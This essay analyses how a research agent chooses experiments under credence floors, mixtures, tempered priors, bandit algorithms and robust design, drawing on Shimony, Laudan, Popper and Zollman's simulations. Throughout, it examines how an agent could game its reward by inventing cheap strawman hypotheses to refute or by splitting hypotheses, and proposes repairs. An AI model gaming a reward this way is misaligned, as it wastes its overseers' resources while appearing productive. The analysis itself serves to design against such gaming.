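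All these comparisons assume that tests take equal effort, but tests of strawmen usually take little. If the agent divides each reward by the effort its test requires, and peeling off a label takes a tenth as much effort as the other tests, then the label test ranks first under the floor and the mixture. Under the tempered prior, it ranks first with the likelier strawmen and second, ahead of Test 2, with the less likely ones.

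An agent can also replace refuted strawmen with new ones. Under the mixture, the label delays N by only one test if the agent adds strawmen once. But if it adds 20 new ones after every test, an easy experiment that earns about 0.15 is always available, while Test 2 earns 0.02. This endless supply of new questions can keep N untested forever.

### Splitting a hypothesis

Tempering has another loophole, which requires no absurd hypotheses. Suppose the agent splits a hypothesis with credence p into n equally likely versions. Each has credence p/n, so their combined weight before rescaling is

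n × (p/n)^β = n^(1−β) × p^β.

Splitting therefore multiplies the hypothesis's raw weight by n^(1−β). Under credence weighting (β = 1), the factor is 1, so splitting has no effect on the raw weight. At β = 1/2, splitting the hypothesis into four versions doubles its raw weight, and splitting it into a hundred multiplies it by ten.

If the agent splits N into a hundred versions that agree on both tests, Test 2 earns 0.243 and outranks Test 1, which falls to 0.193. Splitting A instead lowers Test 2's reward, to 0.042 with four versions and 0.012 with a hundred, which is close to where it started. The splitting need not be deliberate. An accepted theory usually has more worked-out variants than a new one because more people have worked on it, so a tempered prior could end up favouring the theory it was meant to hold back.

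Floors and mixtures have the same weakness in a simpler form, since every version of a hypothesis gets its own minimum weight. But they still give some weight to a hypothesis whose credence the agent has rounded down to zero, as long as it stays on the list. Tempering cannot do this because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

### The uniform mixture in EXP3

The mixture formula has a well-known precedent in the study of bandits, the slot machines from the pricing example. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, assume that an adversary may set the payoffs in any way at all. Their algorithm, EXP3, chooses arm i in each round with probability

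(1 − γ) × (weight of arm i / total weight) + γ/K.

With γ = 0.2, this is the mixture above, except that it uses an arm's record of payoffs instead of a credence. After each pull, EXP3 divides the payoff by the probability of choosing that arm, so a payoff of 1 from an arm with a 1% chance counts as 100. This makes up for how rarely the algorithm pulls unlikely arms. The arm's weight then grows exponentially with its estimated total payoff.

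Auer and colleagues add the uniform part so that the algorithm tries every arm. Otherwise it might miss an arm that pays badly at first and well later, because it would have stopped pulling it. The worry resembles entrenchment, and they prove that the algorithm deals with it. After T rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, and with γ tuned in advance, EXP3's expected total falls short of the best single arm's total by at most

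2.63 × √(T × K × ln K).

Over 1,000 rounds, this comes to about 150 with three arms and about 700 with 23, so 20 worthless arms weaken the guarantee almost fivefold. The tuned value of γ for 23 arms and 1,000 rounds is 0.2. Auer and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm and any number of rounds, some set of payoffs causes a loss on the order of √(KT). Dilution therefore arises because an algorithm has to pull an arm to learn about it, and a better algorithm could not remove the dilution.

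The guarantee is of little use to a laboratory that can run only a few experiments. With three arms, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about round 23, and with 23 arms until about round 500. The guarantee also concerns payoffs, not truth. If the arms are experiments and the payoff is a credence-weighted reward, doing nearly as well as the best arm means earning nearly as much reward as Test 1 would yield, which gives no assurance about N.

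The best single arm is also a poor standard for research, since repeating a noise-free test yields no new information. A second guarantee compares the algorithm with any sequence of arms, but it weakens as the number of switches between arms grows and becomes trivial when the sequence switches in nearly every round. It is therefore close to trivial for an agent that seldom repeats a test.

Later work showed that EXP3 doesn't need the uniform mixture. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves a bound on the expected loss without it, and *Explore no more* (2015) proves one that holds with high probability. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents the simplified algorithm as an improvement and states that seeing only one arm's result worsens the bound by a factor of √K.

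The simplified algorithm needs no added protection because it has a safeguard that credences lack. It keeps a running total of each arm's estimated losses and favours arms with low totals. An arm that it doesn't pull adds nothing to its total while the others keep accumulating losses, so a neglected arm gradually looks better by comparison. Neglecting Test 2 does not raise N's credence in this way, so N may still need protection.

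### Fixed share

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) studies a forecaster who combines the predictions of several experts when different experts are best at different times. In its fixed-share algorithm, the forecaster reweights the experts after every round according to how well they predicted, then takes a small fraction of each expert's weight and redistributes it evenly. This second step applies a uniform mixture to the credences themselves.

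Redistributing some weight after each test lets credence recover quickly when a hypothesis becomes true. Suppose N has been false for months and then becomes true because a new supplier delivers a different form of the enzyme. If Test 2 has a 10% error rate and has come out negative 20 more times than positive, ordinary updating takes about 20 positives to restore N's earlier credence. If the laboratory redistributes 1% of the weight evenly among three hypotheses after each test, N's credence never falls far below a third of a percent, and three positives in a row raise it above one half.

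The guarantee compares the forecaster's losses with those of the best division of the rounds into k + 1 stretches, each with its own best expert. Over ℓ rounds, the extra loss is at most of the order of k log n + k log(ℓ/k), where n is the number of experts. Because this bound grows only with the logarithm of n, a long list of bad experts does little harm. Going from 3 to 23 experts roughly triples log n, but the forecaster incurs the added loss once per stretch rather than in every round.

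Bad experts do little harm here because every round tests all of them. A weather forecaster can score 23 predictions against the same afternoon's rain. In the laboratory, however, Test 1 cannot separate A from N. Herbster and Warmuth note that their algorithms do not identify the best division into stretches and only predict almost as well as it does. Their guarantee does not ensure that anyone will run a test that separates A from N or identify the true hypothesis.

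Fixed share could still counter entrenchment in a way the theorem does not describe. If A and N are the only hypotheses left and the agent runs no test that separates them, redistributing 1% per round shrinks the gap between their credences by 1% each time. After 69 rounds, N has risen from 1.6% to 26%. That increase would be absurd as a change in belief, since no evidence for N has come in, but it makes more sense for a selection weight, because N would gain weight for as long as the agent ignored it. Untested strawmen would gain weight in the same way.

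*Soft-Bayes* (2019) is the work in this literature closest to the strawman problem. It seeks fixed share's guarantees in a fast algorithm that is also robust to "incompetent experts", because a single very bad prediction can cause an extremely large loss. An incompetent expert is not quite a strawman, though, since nobody in that setting is rewarded for adding bad experts and exposing them.

### Robust design can make the neglect worse

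Statisticians also respond to doubtful credences by choosing experiments that remain informative even if the credences are somewhat wrong. The usual version of this approach works against N, although the approach seems to be what N needs.

Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, illustrate the idea with two blood tests. The first almost never misses the disease but gives half of healthy patients a false alarm. The second is wrong about 18% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike. For a patient with a 50% chance of having the disease, both tests have an expected information gain of 0.22 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the true chance is below 50%, the first test is less informative than the second. A cautious doctor who is unsure of the 50% figure therefore chooses the second.

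Their general method considers every prior within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the stated one and ranks experiments by their gain under the worst of these priors. For Test 2, the worst prior is one that leaves N out. The divergence of that prior from the original is

ln(1 / 0.99) = 0.01005 nats,

which is well within the range of 0.001 to 0.2 that Go and Isaac use in their numerical tests. As soon as the permitted divergence reaches this value, the worst-case gain of Test 2 drops from 0.056 nats to zero. Test 1 drops only from 0.669 to 0.628. The method that they recommend in practice replaces the exact gain with a linear approximation, which leaves Test 2 with 0.010 nats and Test 1 with 0.638. The ratio between the two tests still grows from 12 to 1 to about 64 to 1.

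Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat design as a game against an adversarial nature that can distort the credences and the predictions together. A number α between 0 and 1 expresses how far the experimenter trusts the model, and at α = 1 the criterion is the ordinary expected information gain. For the noise-free tests here, their criterion becomes

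α/(α − 1) × ln Σ P(y)^(1/α), summed over the possible results y.

At α = 1/2, Test 1 scores 0.646 nats and Test 2 scores 0.020, a ratio of 32 to 1. Abdulsamad and colleagues show that, for α near 1, the criterion approximately subtracts a penalty for variation in how much an experiment reveals. Test 2 yields 4.6 nats if N is true and 0.01 if N is false, so at α = 0.9 it loses almost a fifth of its score, while Test 1 loses less than half a percent.

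Both methods guard against experiments that turn out less informative than expected, and they can do this well. In a simulated comparison of two treatments whose results varied more than the model assumed, Abdulsamad and colleagues reduced the average error from 0.106 to 0.071 by lowering α from 1 to 0.115. But Test 2 is less informative than expected 99 times in 100 even when the credences are right, so a criterion that penalizes such shortfalls ranks it even lower.

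Go and Isaac's "risk-loving" criterion, which takes the best prior in the neighbourhood instead of the worst, looks more useful for N, although they use it to correct numerical methods that underestimate information gain. At the divergence that would have removed N, the best prior for Test 2 gives N a credence of 2.7%, and the gain rises from 0.056 to 0.124 nats. Peeling off the label to refute the 20 one-in-a-million strawmen gains 0.018 nats, which is 76 times the ordinary figure but only a seventh of Test 2's gain. Splitting the strawmen makes no difference, because the divergence depends on their total credence, not their number.

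The drawback is having to choose a radius. At a divergence of 0.1, Test 2 gains 0.28 nats and the label gains 0.087, so the advantage over strawmen shrinks to about three to one. Go and Isaac think it unlikely that anyone can choose the right radius in advance in most cases.

### Tempering the likelihood is a different operation

The robust methods also use exponents, which makes them easy to confuse with tempered priors. After an experiment, Abdulsamad and colleagues update credences in proportion to

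prior × likelihood^α.

The exponent weakens the evidence but leaves the prior unchanged. With a 10% error rate, one positive result on Test 2 normally multiplies the odds of N by nine and raises its credence from 1% to 8.3%. At α = 1/2, the same result multiplies the odds by three, and N reaches only 2.9%. Tempering the likelihood therefore makes it harder for evidence to raise the credence of N. Tempering the prior in the selection weights instead makes the agent look for that evidence sooner, without changing how much the evidence counts.

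*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) also leaves the prior unchanged. It replaces the likelihood with a loss function that can discount suspicious data. In the paper's example, an experimenter tries to locate two hidden objects from signal readings, some of which are corrupt. The paper's method finds both objects, while standard design finds neither.

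One weighting function reduces the influence of results far from a chosen centre, and earlier work suggests using the current model's average prediction as that centre. A reading three standard deviations away then gets about a third of the maximum weight. This makes sense for a faulty sensor, but it also reduces the influence of a result that only N predicts, because that result is far from the average prediction of a model that gives N a credence of 1%.

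Barlas and colleagues offer some support for selection weights. They argue that someone who knows their model is incomplete doesn't have to weight possible outcomes by how likely they seem, and they define a "pseudo-expected utility" that uses other weights. However, they want the same loss function to govern both the choice of experiments and the inferences from them. An agent that uses one set of weights to choose tests and another to state its beliefs gives up that kind of consistency.

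### Repairs

Three changes to the floor would restore much of its strawman resistance. They are proposals, and the figures for them are again own arithmetic.

A designer could cap the total weight that floors assign. Suppose all hypotheses with a credence below 0.05 share 5% of the weight equally, and the other 95% is split according to the credences. Without strawmen, N gets the whole 5% and Test 2 earns 0.056, more than with the plain floor. With 20 strawmen, peeling off the label earns 0.045 instead of 0.250. But the strawmen still dilute N's weight, because N now shares the 5% with all 20 of them. Test 2 then earns 0.012, barely more than with no protection.

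Weighting families of hypotheses addresses the dilution. The 20 strawmen make the same prediction for every available test, so the designer can treat them as one family with one floor. With the plain floor of 0.05 per family, Test 2 and peeling off the label both earn 0.044, and adding more strawmen to the family changes nothing. If the designer combines families with the 5% cap, Test 2 earns 0.033 and peeling off the label earns 0.024.

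Families also remove the reward for splitting under a tempered prior if the designer applies the exponent to the family's total credence and then divides the result among its members in proportion to their credences. The 20 strawmen then earn 0.003 together instead of 0.013, and the more likely ones earn 0.028 instead of 0.104.

An agent can get around families by making its strawmen differ slightly. If one strawman blames the ink and another the glue, a tube with a glued but blank label would distinguish them, so they would count as separate families. A designer can group hypotheses more broadly, by the kind of cause they propose, but then two serious rivals may share one floor. Deciding how broadly to group hypotheses takes judgement about what each one claims, as well as a list of its predictions.

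Floors should also stop applying to hypotheses that have been refuted. The rule max(p, 0.05) raises a credence of zero to 0.05, so an agent that had just refuted all 20 strawmen could peel the label off another tube and earn 0.250 again. Likewise, repeating Test 2 after a negative result has ruled out N still earns 0.045. Deleting refuted hypotheses from the list solves this for noise-free tests, but noisy results never reduce a credence to zero.

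A workable rule would stop protecting a hypothesis after it fails a fair test, meaning one for which the hypothesis and its rivals clearly predicted different results in advance. If each run has a 10% error rate, repeating the test until two results agree lowers the risk of wrongly ending protection for a true hypothesis from 10% to 2.8%, and takes 2.2 runs on average.

At that rate, protecting 100 hypotheses like N would take about 220 runs. The laboratory would expect one to be true and would almost certainly keep it, but about three false ones would also pass, so it would need a second round to tell them apart. That is a lot of runs for one discovery, but the number is limited, whereas a permanent floor would keep assigning runs to hypotheses that have already failed.

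Expiry works against strawmen only if a refuted one cannot be reintroduced under another name. New members of a family that has failed should therefore start without a floor unless whoever proposes them explains why the earlier result doesn't apply. Someone also has to decide which new families deserve a floor, which depends on what makes a hypothesis a serious rival.

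## Philosophers on which hypotheses deserve a minimum credence

In his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*, the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony addressed what makes a hypothesis serious. His central rule, the tempering condition, requires giving every seriously proposed hypothesis a prior credence high enough that an investigation could lead to accepting it.

The tempering condition addresses a complaint about Bayesian reasoning. *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2013), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, retells a joke about a statistician who announces that a hypothesis has passed a stringent test, although it is too improbable to believe. The post argues that the joke embarrasses the Bayesian rather than the statistician it was meant to mock, because a Bayesian can keep any hypothesis unbelievable by giving it a low enough prior. If the prior is one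 in a million and the test is wrong 1% of the time, a pass raises the credence only to about one in 10,000. The tempering condition rules out such a low prior for a serious hypothesis.

The required prior depends on the investigation. Suppose a laboratory accepts a hypothesis at a credence of 95%, and each test has a 10% error rate, so that a favourable result multiplies the odds by nine. If N starts at 1%, three favourable results raise it to 88% and a fourth to 98.5%. N's credence meets the condition if the laboratory can run four tests. If it can run only three, N has to start at about 2.5%. With a credence floor, by contrast, the designer fixes the number in advance.

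An agent that meets the condition may still stop before running Test 2 if tests are costly, leaving N untested. Shimony was concerned with drawing conclusions from evidence, but N is neglected earlier, when the agent decides what evidence to collect.

### The argument that nothing is lost

Shimony, in *Vindication* (1975), credits the idea to Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, who published it in 1939. Jeffreys wanted exact laws to be confirmable. Suppose an astronomer knows that gravity weakens with some power of distance and spreads credence evenly over all powers between 1 and 3. Each exact power, including 2, then has zero credence, so no measurement can confirm the inverse-square law. Jeffreys proposed giving the exact law a positive credence of its own.

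Shimony defends the condition with a vindication, an argument that someone with a certain goal has nothing to lose by using a method, even if nobody can prove that the method will work. He argues that refusing to favour serious hypotheses over frivolous ones, or over ones that nobody has suggested, amounts to doubting that people can guess well about nature. If people can guess well, this doubt may keep them from systematic knowledge, and if they can't, they gain nothing by doubting, because such knowledge was out of reach anyway.

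The argument works better for credences than for choosing experiments. Raising N's credence from 0.1% to 1% takes less than one percentage point from its rivals. But testing N uses laboratory time, so someone with a limited budget does have something to lose. A hundred hypotheses like N would need about 220 runs under the expiry rule described earlier.

### Teller's objections and Shimony's reply

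*Vindication* is a reply to an essay by the philosopher Paul Teller in the same volume, *Induction, Probability, and Confirmation* (Maxwell and Anderson, 1975). According to Shimony, Teller accepted the tempering condition but objected to the case for it. One objection was that Shimony had not fully defined "seriously proposed", so nobody could tell how restrictive the condition was.

This is another form of the strawman problem. If a hypothesis counts as serious once somebody has written it down with a prediction attached, the ten stories about the label on the tube qualify. Requiring experts to find it plausible would exclude those stories but might also exclude N. Shimony himself recognized that any precise definition of "serious" would be arbitrary and that a vague one would leave too much to personal judgement.

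Shimony's solution is a rough criterion that he thinks most researchers already use. A serious proposal is one made in circumstances that have favoured good hypotheses in the past, such as immersion in the subject and the use of great predecessors' work as a model. This could be read narrowly, so that only people with credentials from successful scientific institutions can make serious proposals, but Shimony prefers a wider reading, on which anyone can if the circumstances meet the standards those institutions uphold. He doesn't think the remaining vagueness is crucial.

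The vagueness matters more when one agent writes the whole list. On the narrow reading, a hypothesis qualifies because of who proposed it. N and the label stories have the same proposer, so either all of them qualify or none do. The wide reading could distinguish them by how the agent arrived at each, but someone would have to check the agent's account of how it did so. Shimony also warns that matters become more complex when an investigator has "motives other than desire for the truth", and an agent that earns reward by refuting its own suggestions is in a similar position.

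Teller also objected that, however one defines a serious hypothesis, it is a question of fact whether such hypotheses are likelier than others to be close to the truth, and no argument made in advance of experience can settle it. Shimony conceded that he had probably been wrong to separate the two kinds of argument so sharply, but he denied that the history of science could settle the question alone. Most truths that scientists seek are universal generalisations, which go beyond any finite body of data, so estimating how often serious proposals come near them requires an enormous extrapolation. He thought Teller would at some point also have to argue that nothing is lost by extrapolating. Two decades later, in *Empirical and Rational Components in Scientific Confirmation*, Shimony (1995) started from the world view that the sciences suggest and only then asked what method would suit it, an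 order closer to Teller's.

Teller's question is easier to answer for the hypotheses an AI agent usually tests. A laboratory can settle a narrow question such as whether a product blocks an enzyme, so a designer can count how often hypotheses from a given source turn out to be true. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Salmon interprets priors in general this way, as estimates of how often hypotheses of a certain kind succeed. But the count requires many tests. A source whose hypotheses are true 1% of the time has a 5% chance of producing 300 false ones in a row, so a designer needs roughly 300 refutations in a row to seriously doubt a claimed rate of 1%.

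Shimony also argued that openness to new hypotheses is safe because researchers can evaluate them critically afterwards. Teller doubted that anyone could show in advance that these evaluations would be reliable. Shimony replied that when two researchers disagree about how likely a result is under a hypothesis, they can often run a further check. For example, if one biochemist suspects that the added product is contaminated, they can test the bottle. An agent that assigns its own likelihoods would need the same kind of check, since it could otherwise save a protected hypothesis from contrary evidence by changing the hypothesis's predictions.

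### Cromwell's rule and the limit on equal treatment

Lindley, whose measure of information underlies expected information gain, coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice never to assign a credence of 0 or 1 to a claim that logic alone doesn't settle. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a credence of zero. Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, for which he thought a credence of one in a million would do.

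Cromwell's rule is much weaker than the tempering condition. A hypothesis with a credence of one in a million satisfies it, but would need eight favourable results at a 10% error rate to reach 95%. The rule can therefore cover strawmen without giving them much weight. For serious hypotheses, Salmon draws on experience to support the same advice. Scientists' serious proposals have sometimes succeeded, which counts against a credence of 0, and claims of infallibility have failed, which counts against a credence of 1. But this evidence shows only that the minimum should be above zero, not whether it should be 5% or one in a million.

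A higher minimum can't extend to every hypothesis. If only one hypothesis on a list can be true, the credences sum to at most 1, so at most 1/ε hypotheses can have a credence of ε or more. A minimum of 5% allows 20 hypotheses, and a minimum of 1% allows 100. In practice the limit is lower, because established hypotheses have most of the credence. If A and B have a combined credence of 90%, only two others can have 5% each, or ten can have 1% each.

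The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* points out that the hypothesis that all emeralds are green has endless rivals, one for every date, on which emeralds are green up to that date and blue afterwards. If logical form alone determines the priors, all of these hypotheses get the same credence, which has to be zero or infinitesimally close to it. The encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic* concludes more generally that logical structure can't determine how plausible a scientific hypothesis is. So an automatic check that a hypothesis is consistent and well formed won't distinguish N from a story about glue.

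Selection weights don't escape the limit either, because rescaling them pushes each hypothesis below its promised minimum as the list grows.

### Hypotheses that are not on the list

The enzyme example allowed only two explanations, blocking and decay. Shimony's remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Salmon gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who could treat the particle and wave theories of light as mutually exclusive but could not be sure that either was true. Shimony recommends giving the catch-all a fairly high prior and explicit hypotheses fairly low ones, because science is difficult and first guesses often fail.

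A catch-all allows for the possibility that the list is incomplete, but an experiment-choosing agent can do little with it. It doesn't predict any particular result, so there is no obvious way to calculate how well a test separates it from A, B or N. If it holds 30% of the credence and the reward counts only the explicit hypotheses, each pair's product falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its former value. Both tests' rewards therefore fall by about half, and the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose the agent runs a test only if the reward exceeds 0.010. Without a catch-all, the reward for Test 2 after a negative result on Test 1 is 0.016, so the agent runs it. With a catch-all that still holds 30%, the reward is 0.008, so the agent stops without testing N.

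The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to take the catch-all hypothesis seriously. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well as the accepted ones. If he is right, today's scientists are probably missing such theories too. A credence floor can't help with these unconceived alternatives because they aren't on the list of hypotheses. To find them, a laboratory has to spend some of its effort proposing new hypotheses or taking measurements where no listed hypothesis predicts anything interesting. A reward for distinguishing between the listed hypotheses gives no credit for either activity.

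### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. A scientist can reasonably pursue a theory without accepting it. This supports keeping selection weights separate from credences, because an agent can then pursue N without overstating how likely it is.

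However, Laudan's distinction doesn't support extra weight for every unlikely hypothesis. He thought a theory deserves pursuit when it is solving problems faster than its rivals, and a newly proposed hypothesis has no such record.

The two judgements are also hard to keep apart. *The Appraisal of Theories* (1991) discusses whether arguments about plausibility only help scientists find ideas or also help to justify them. In Bayes' theorem they help to justify them, because they determine the prior. If N seems worth testing because it resembles a hypothesis that succeeded elsewhere, the resemblance is also a reason to raise the credence in N, and the agent should do that instead of adding a separate bonus. A separate selection weight needs a reason that has no bearing on whether N is true, such as that the test is cheap, that other laboratories are ignoring N, or that a great deal depends on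 the answer.

A designer can check whether such a reason is strong enough. If a hypothesis matters V times as much as an ordinary one, its weight should be proportional to V times its credence. Before rescaling, a floor of 0.05 treats N as five times as important as an ordinary hypothesis, which is easy to defend if N would overturn accepted theory. The same floor treats a one-in-a-million story about the colour of a label as 50,000 times as important, which is absurd. This is the best argument against a floor that ignores content, but it does not rule out a weight based on a hypothesis's stated consequences.

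### Popper's preference for improbable conjectures

Karl Popper would have rejected the idea that a low probability counts against a theory. He held that science should seek theories with a lot of content, meaning those that rule out many possible results, and that such theories are improbable for that very reason. For example, "product blocks the enzyme and halves its speed at a concentration of two millimolar" can't be more probable than "product blocks the enzyme", because the first claim is true only if the second is. But the first claim is more informative to a biochemist and easier to refute.

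A Bayesian can value a hypothesis's content without valuing its improbability. For example, the claim that the label's colour slows the reaction, but only on Tuesdays, has more content than the claim that the colour slows the reaction, but nobody should prefer it for that reason. When two hypotheses have equally valuable content, there is good reason to test the more probable one first. Popper thought that refuting a theory always brings scientists nearer to the truth, provided the theory was a serious attempt to solve a problem. His view therefore needs a definition of "serious" as much as Shimony's does.

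By Bayes' theorem, a successful prediction also raises a hypothesis's credence more when the result was less expected. If a hypothesis implies a result, observing that result multiplies the hypothesis's credence by 1/P(E), where P(E) is how strongly the researcher expected the result beforehand. Salmon's example is the wave theory of light, which implies a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. Hardly anyone who did not know the theory would expect the spot, so seeing it is strong evidence for the theory.

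This surprise has a limit, because P(E) can't be lower than the credence of a hypothesis that implies E. The credence of a hypothesis at 1% can therefore rise by at most a factor of 100. A positive result on Test 2 raises N's credence by exactly that factor, but only if somebody runs the test. The Bayesian reply explains why improbable theories can end up with high credence, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to test them early.

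### Four eligibility tests

Salmon sorts the considerations scientists use into three groups. Formal criteria concern whether a hypothesis is consistent with itself and with accepted laws. Material criteria concern its content, such as its simplicity or its analogy with something known. Pragmatic criteria concern who proposed it and how. He dismisses Immanuel Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* on formal grounds, because it explained biblical miracles by events that would violate the conservation of angular momentum.

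These are good reasons for a low credence, but they are a poor test of which hypotheses deserve a minimum credence. A novel hypothesis often has a low credence because it conflicts with accepted theory. Denying it a minimum for the same reason counts the conflict twice and excludes the hypotheses the minimum is meant to protect. A test based on conflict with conservation laws also wouldn't exclude stories about ink, since they don't contradict any of those laws.

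A designer might instead require that a hypothesis fit the existing data, explain a known anomaly, make a risky prediction or have an independent proposer. Salmon describes two true hypotheses that can serve as test cases. The first is Copernicus's claim that the Earth orbits the sun. It implied that the stars should appear to shift during the year, but the best observations of the time showed no shift, which his supporters could explain only by assuming that the stars were extremely distant. The second is that an electric current affects a magnet, which Hans Christian Oersted confirmed in 1820. Batteries had been available since 1800, but physicists knew that static charge had no effect on a compass needle, and metaphysical commitments had apparently kept others from trying the experiment.

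| Eligibility test | True hypothesis it could exclude | How the label stories pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fits existing data | Copernicus's, because nobody could see the stars shift | Every reaction that slowed was in a labelled tube |
| Explains a known anomaly | Oersted's, which no puzzling observation called for | The agent invented them to explain the slowing |
| Makes a risky prediction | Copernicus's before the telescope, if current instruments must be able to check the prediction | They predict that an unlabelled tube will not slow |
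| Has an independent proposer | Oersted's, if nobody else had suggested it | A second copy of the agent can propose them |

Requiring a risky prediction is the least useful against strawmen, because a strawman earns its reward by making a prediction that is almost sure to fail. Requiring a hypothesis to fit the data is nearly as weak, since an agent can write one to match any results it has already seen. Requiring it to explain an anomaly would work better if the explanation had to include a mechanism. Chemicals do leach out of plastic tubes and disturb enzymes, so a glue hypothesis would be worth testing if it specified the chemical and how it got through the tube wall. But Copernicus could not say what kept the Earth moving, so requiring a mechanism would also exclude some true hypotheses.

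Requiring an independent proposer is the most promising of the four tests, provided that "independent" means having nothing to gain from the refutation. A biochemist who would have to spend a week on the experiment probably counts as independent, but a second copy of the agent that shares the reward doesn't. The test would still exclude hypotheses that only one person believes in, so it works better as one way for a hypothesis to qualify for a minimum credence than as a requirement for all of them.

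Any of these tests will let some strawmen through, and an agent can submit as many as it likes. If one in ten passes, an agent that submits 1,000 gets 100 accepted, which at 1% each would take up all the credence. So the designer also has to limit the number of protected places. Ten places at 1% each would cap the strawmen's share at 10%, and a hypothesis that had a place would keep its full 1% however many others were waiting. But N might not get a place. If the designer filled them by lottery from N and the 100 accepted strawmen, N's chance would be about one in ten.

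## Simulated research communities that test what they believe

Computer simulations can show how often a research community abandons a true hypothesis, because the programmer decides which hypothesis is true. In the best-known models, simulated scientists choose each experiment based on their current beliefs, and a run of misleading results can make them abandon the true hypothesis permanently.

### A better treatment abandoned

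Zollman's 2007 philosophy paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. Their credences that it is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each researcher works on the treatment they think is better, so only the two with credences above 0.5 try the new one. Both get mildly disappointing results, each of which has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. After all four hear both results, their credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now favours the new treatment, and further work on the old one reveals nothing about the new one, so the community never returns to it. This has a 16% chance of happening. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard her colleague's result, her credence would have been about 0.56 and she would have continued working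 on the new treatment.

The full model comes from the economists Bala and Goyal. Each simulated scientist starts with a credence drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In every round, each scientist tries the option they favour, then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of their contacts. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

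Zollman ran each network 10,000 times. Communities arranged in a ring, where each scientist hears from only two neighbours, found the better treatment more often but more slowly than communities where everyone hears from everyone. Across all possible networks of six scientists, the success rate ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to success from around 200 rounds to more than 1,000.

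These scientists follow a rule that is harsher on unlikely hypotheses than credence weighting is. It resembles a tempered prior with an exponent far above 1 instead of below it, which gives nearly all the weight to the leading hypothesis. The scientists also want good outcomes, whereas the pairwise reward depends only on separating hypotheses. Under that reward, trying the old treatment would bring nothing, because it doesn't separate the hypotheses, but even the most sceptical of the four researchers would receive 0.18 × 0.82 × 0.2 = 0.03 for trying the new one again. An agent whose reward isn't reduced by running tests would therefore keep trying the new treatment.

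The trap returns if there is more to learn about the old treatment. Zollman's researchers can still refine how they deliver it or reduce its side effects. An equally noisy test between two equally likely ways of delivering it would earn 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, more than the sceptic would earn for returning to the new treatment.

### How much the starting credence matters

The starting credences in this model average one half, so the simulations show how a community loses a promising hypothesis, not how it ignores one that, like N, is unlikely. Zollman did not vary the starting credence in the truth separately, but a short calculation shows what varying it would do in a community that shares every result.

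Ville's inequality, a general result in probability theory, implies that if a hypothesis is true and the researchers use the correct likelihoods, the chance that its odds ever fall to a fraction f of their starting value is at most f. The most optimistic of the four researchers begins with odds of 1.94 to 1, and the group gives up when those odds reach 1 to 1, which is 0.52 of the starting value. The risk that the group gives up on the better treatment is therefore at most 52%, and it is close to that when each result changes the credences only slightly.

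Averaging this bound over evenly drawn starting credences gives a success rate of at least 81% for six scientists and 98.99% for a hundred. This is consistent with the simulations in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017), where 99.12% of communities of a hundred fully connected scientists found the better option.

The calculation also explains why large communities do so well here. The more scientists there are, the more likely one of them is to start out very confident and keep testing through a run of bad results. A hundred copies of one AI agent, all starting at 0.66 and sharing their results, would have no such member, so the 52% bound would be no lower for them than for a single agent. If all the copies started at 1%, none would ever try the new treatment.

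The credence at which the community gives up on an unlikely hypothesis therefore matters as much as the hypothesis's starting credence. If a laboratory keeps testing N until its credence has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, the risk of dropping N when it is true is at most 10%. The maximum risk is the same for a hypothesis that starts at 50% and is dropped at 9%. In Zollman's model, hypotheses with low credence go untested because scientists stop testing every hypothesis at 50%.

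### Sparse communication and stubborn scientists

Sparse networks help because a misleading result reaches only a few people. Zollman compared a fully connected group of six with the most reliable six-person network. After disappointing results from the new treatment, about four times as many scientists in the fully connected group changed their choice. When only one scientist was still trying the new treatment, the fully connected group was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it in the next round.

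Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, showed that a community can keep both options under study either by limiting information or by giving its members extreme initial beliefs, which make them slow to change their minds. In this version of the model, a scientist's starting belief works like a record of past patients. Someone who starts as if they had seen the new treatment succeed three times and fail twice estimates its success rate at 60%, and two more failures lower the estimate to 43%. If the old treatment works half the time, that scientist gives up on the new one. Someone who starts as if they had seen thirty successes and twenty failures also estimates 60%, but two more failures lower the estimate only to 58%, so that scientist keeps testing the new treatment.

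A community shouldn't combine the two remedies, limited information and extreme beliefs, because the disagreement then never ends and the community fails to settle on the better option. Stubbornness also helps N only if the stubborn scientists favour it. Scientists who believe just as firmly that N is false would need far more evidence to be persuaded.

Rosenstock and colleagues questioned how often sparse communication helps. Zollman had reported that the networks ranked in the same order at every setting of the model. But the two options in his simulations had nearly equal success rates, 50% and 50.1%. Even after 1,000 trials, the better option looks worse about 46% of the time.

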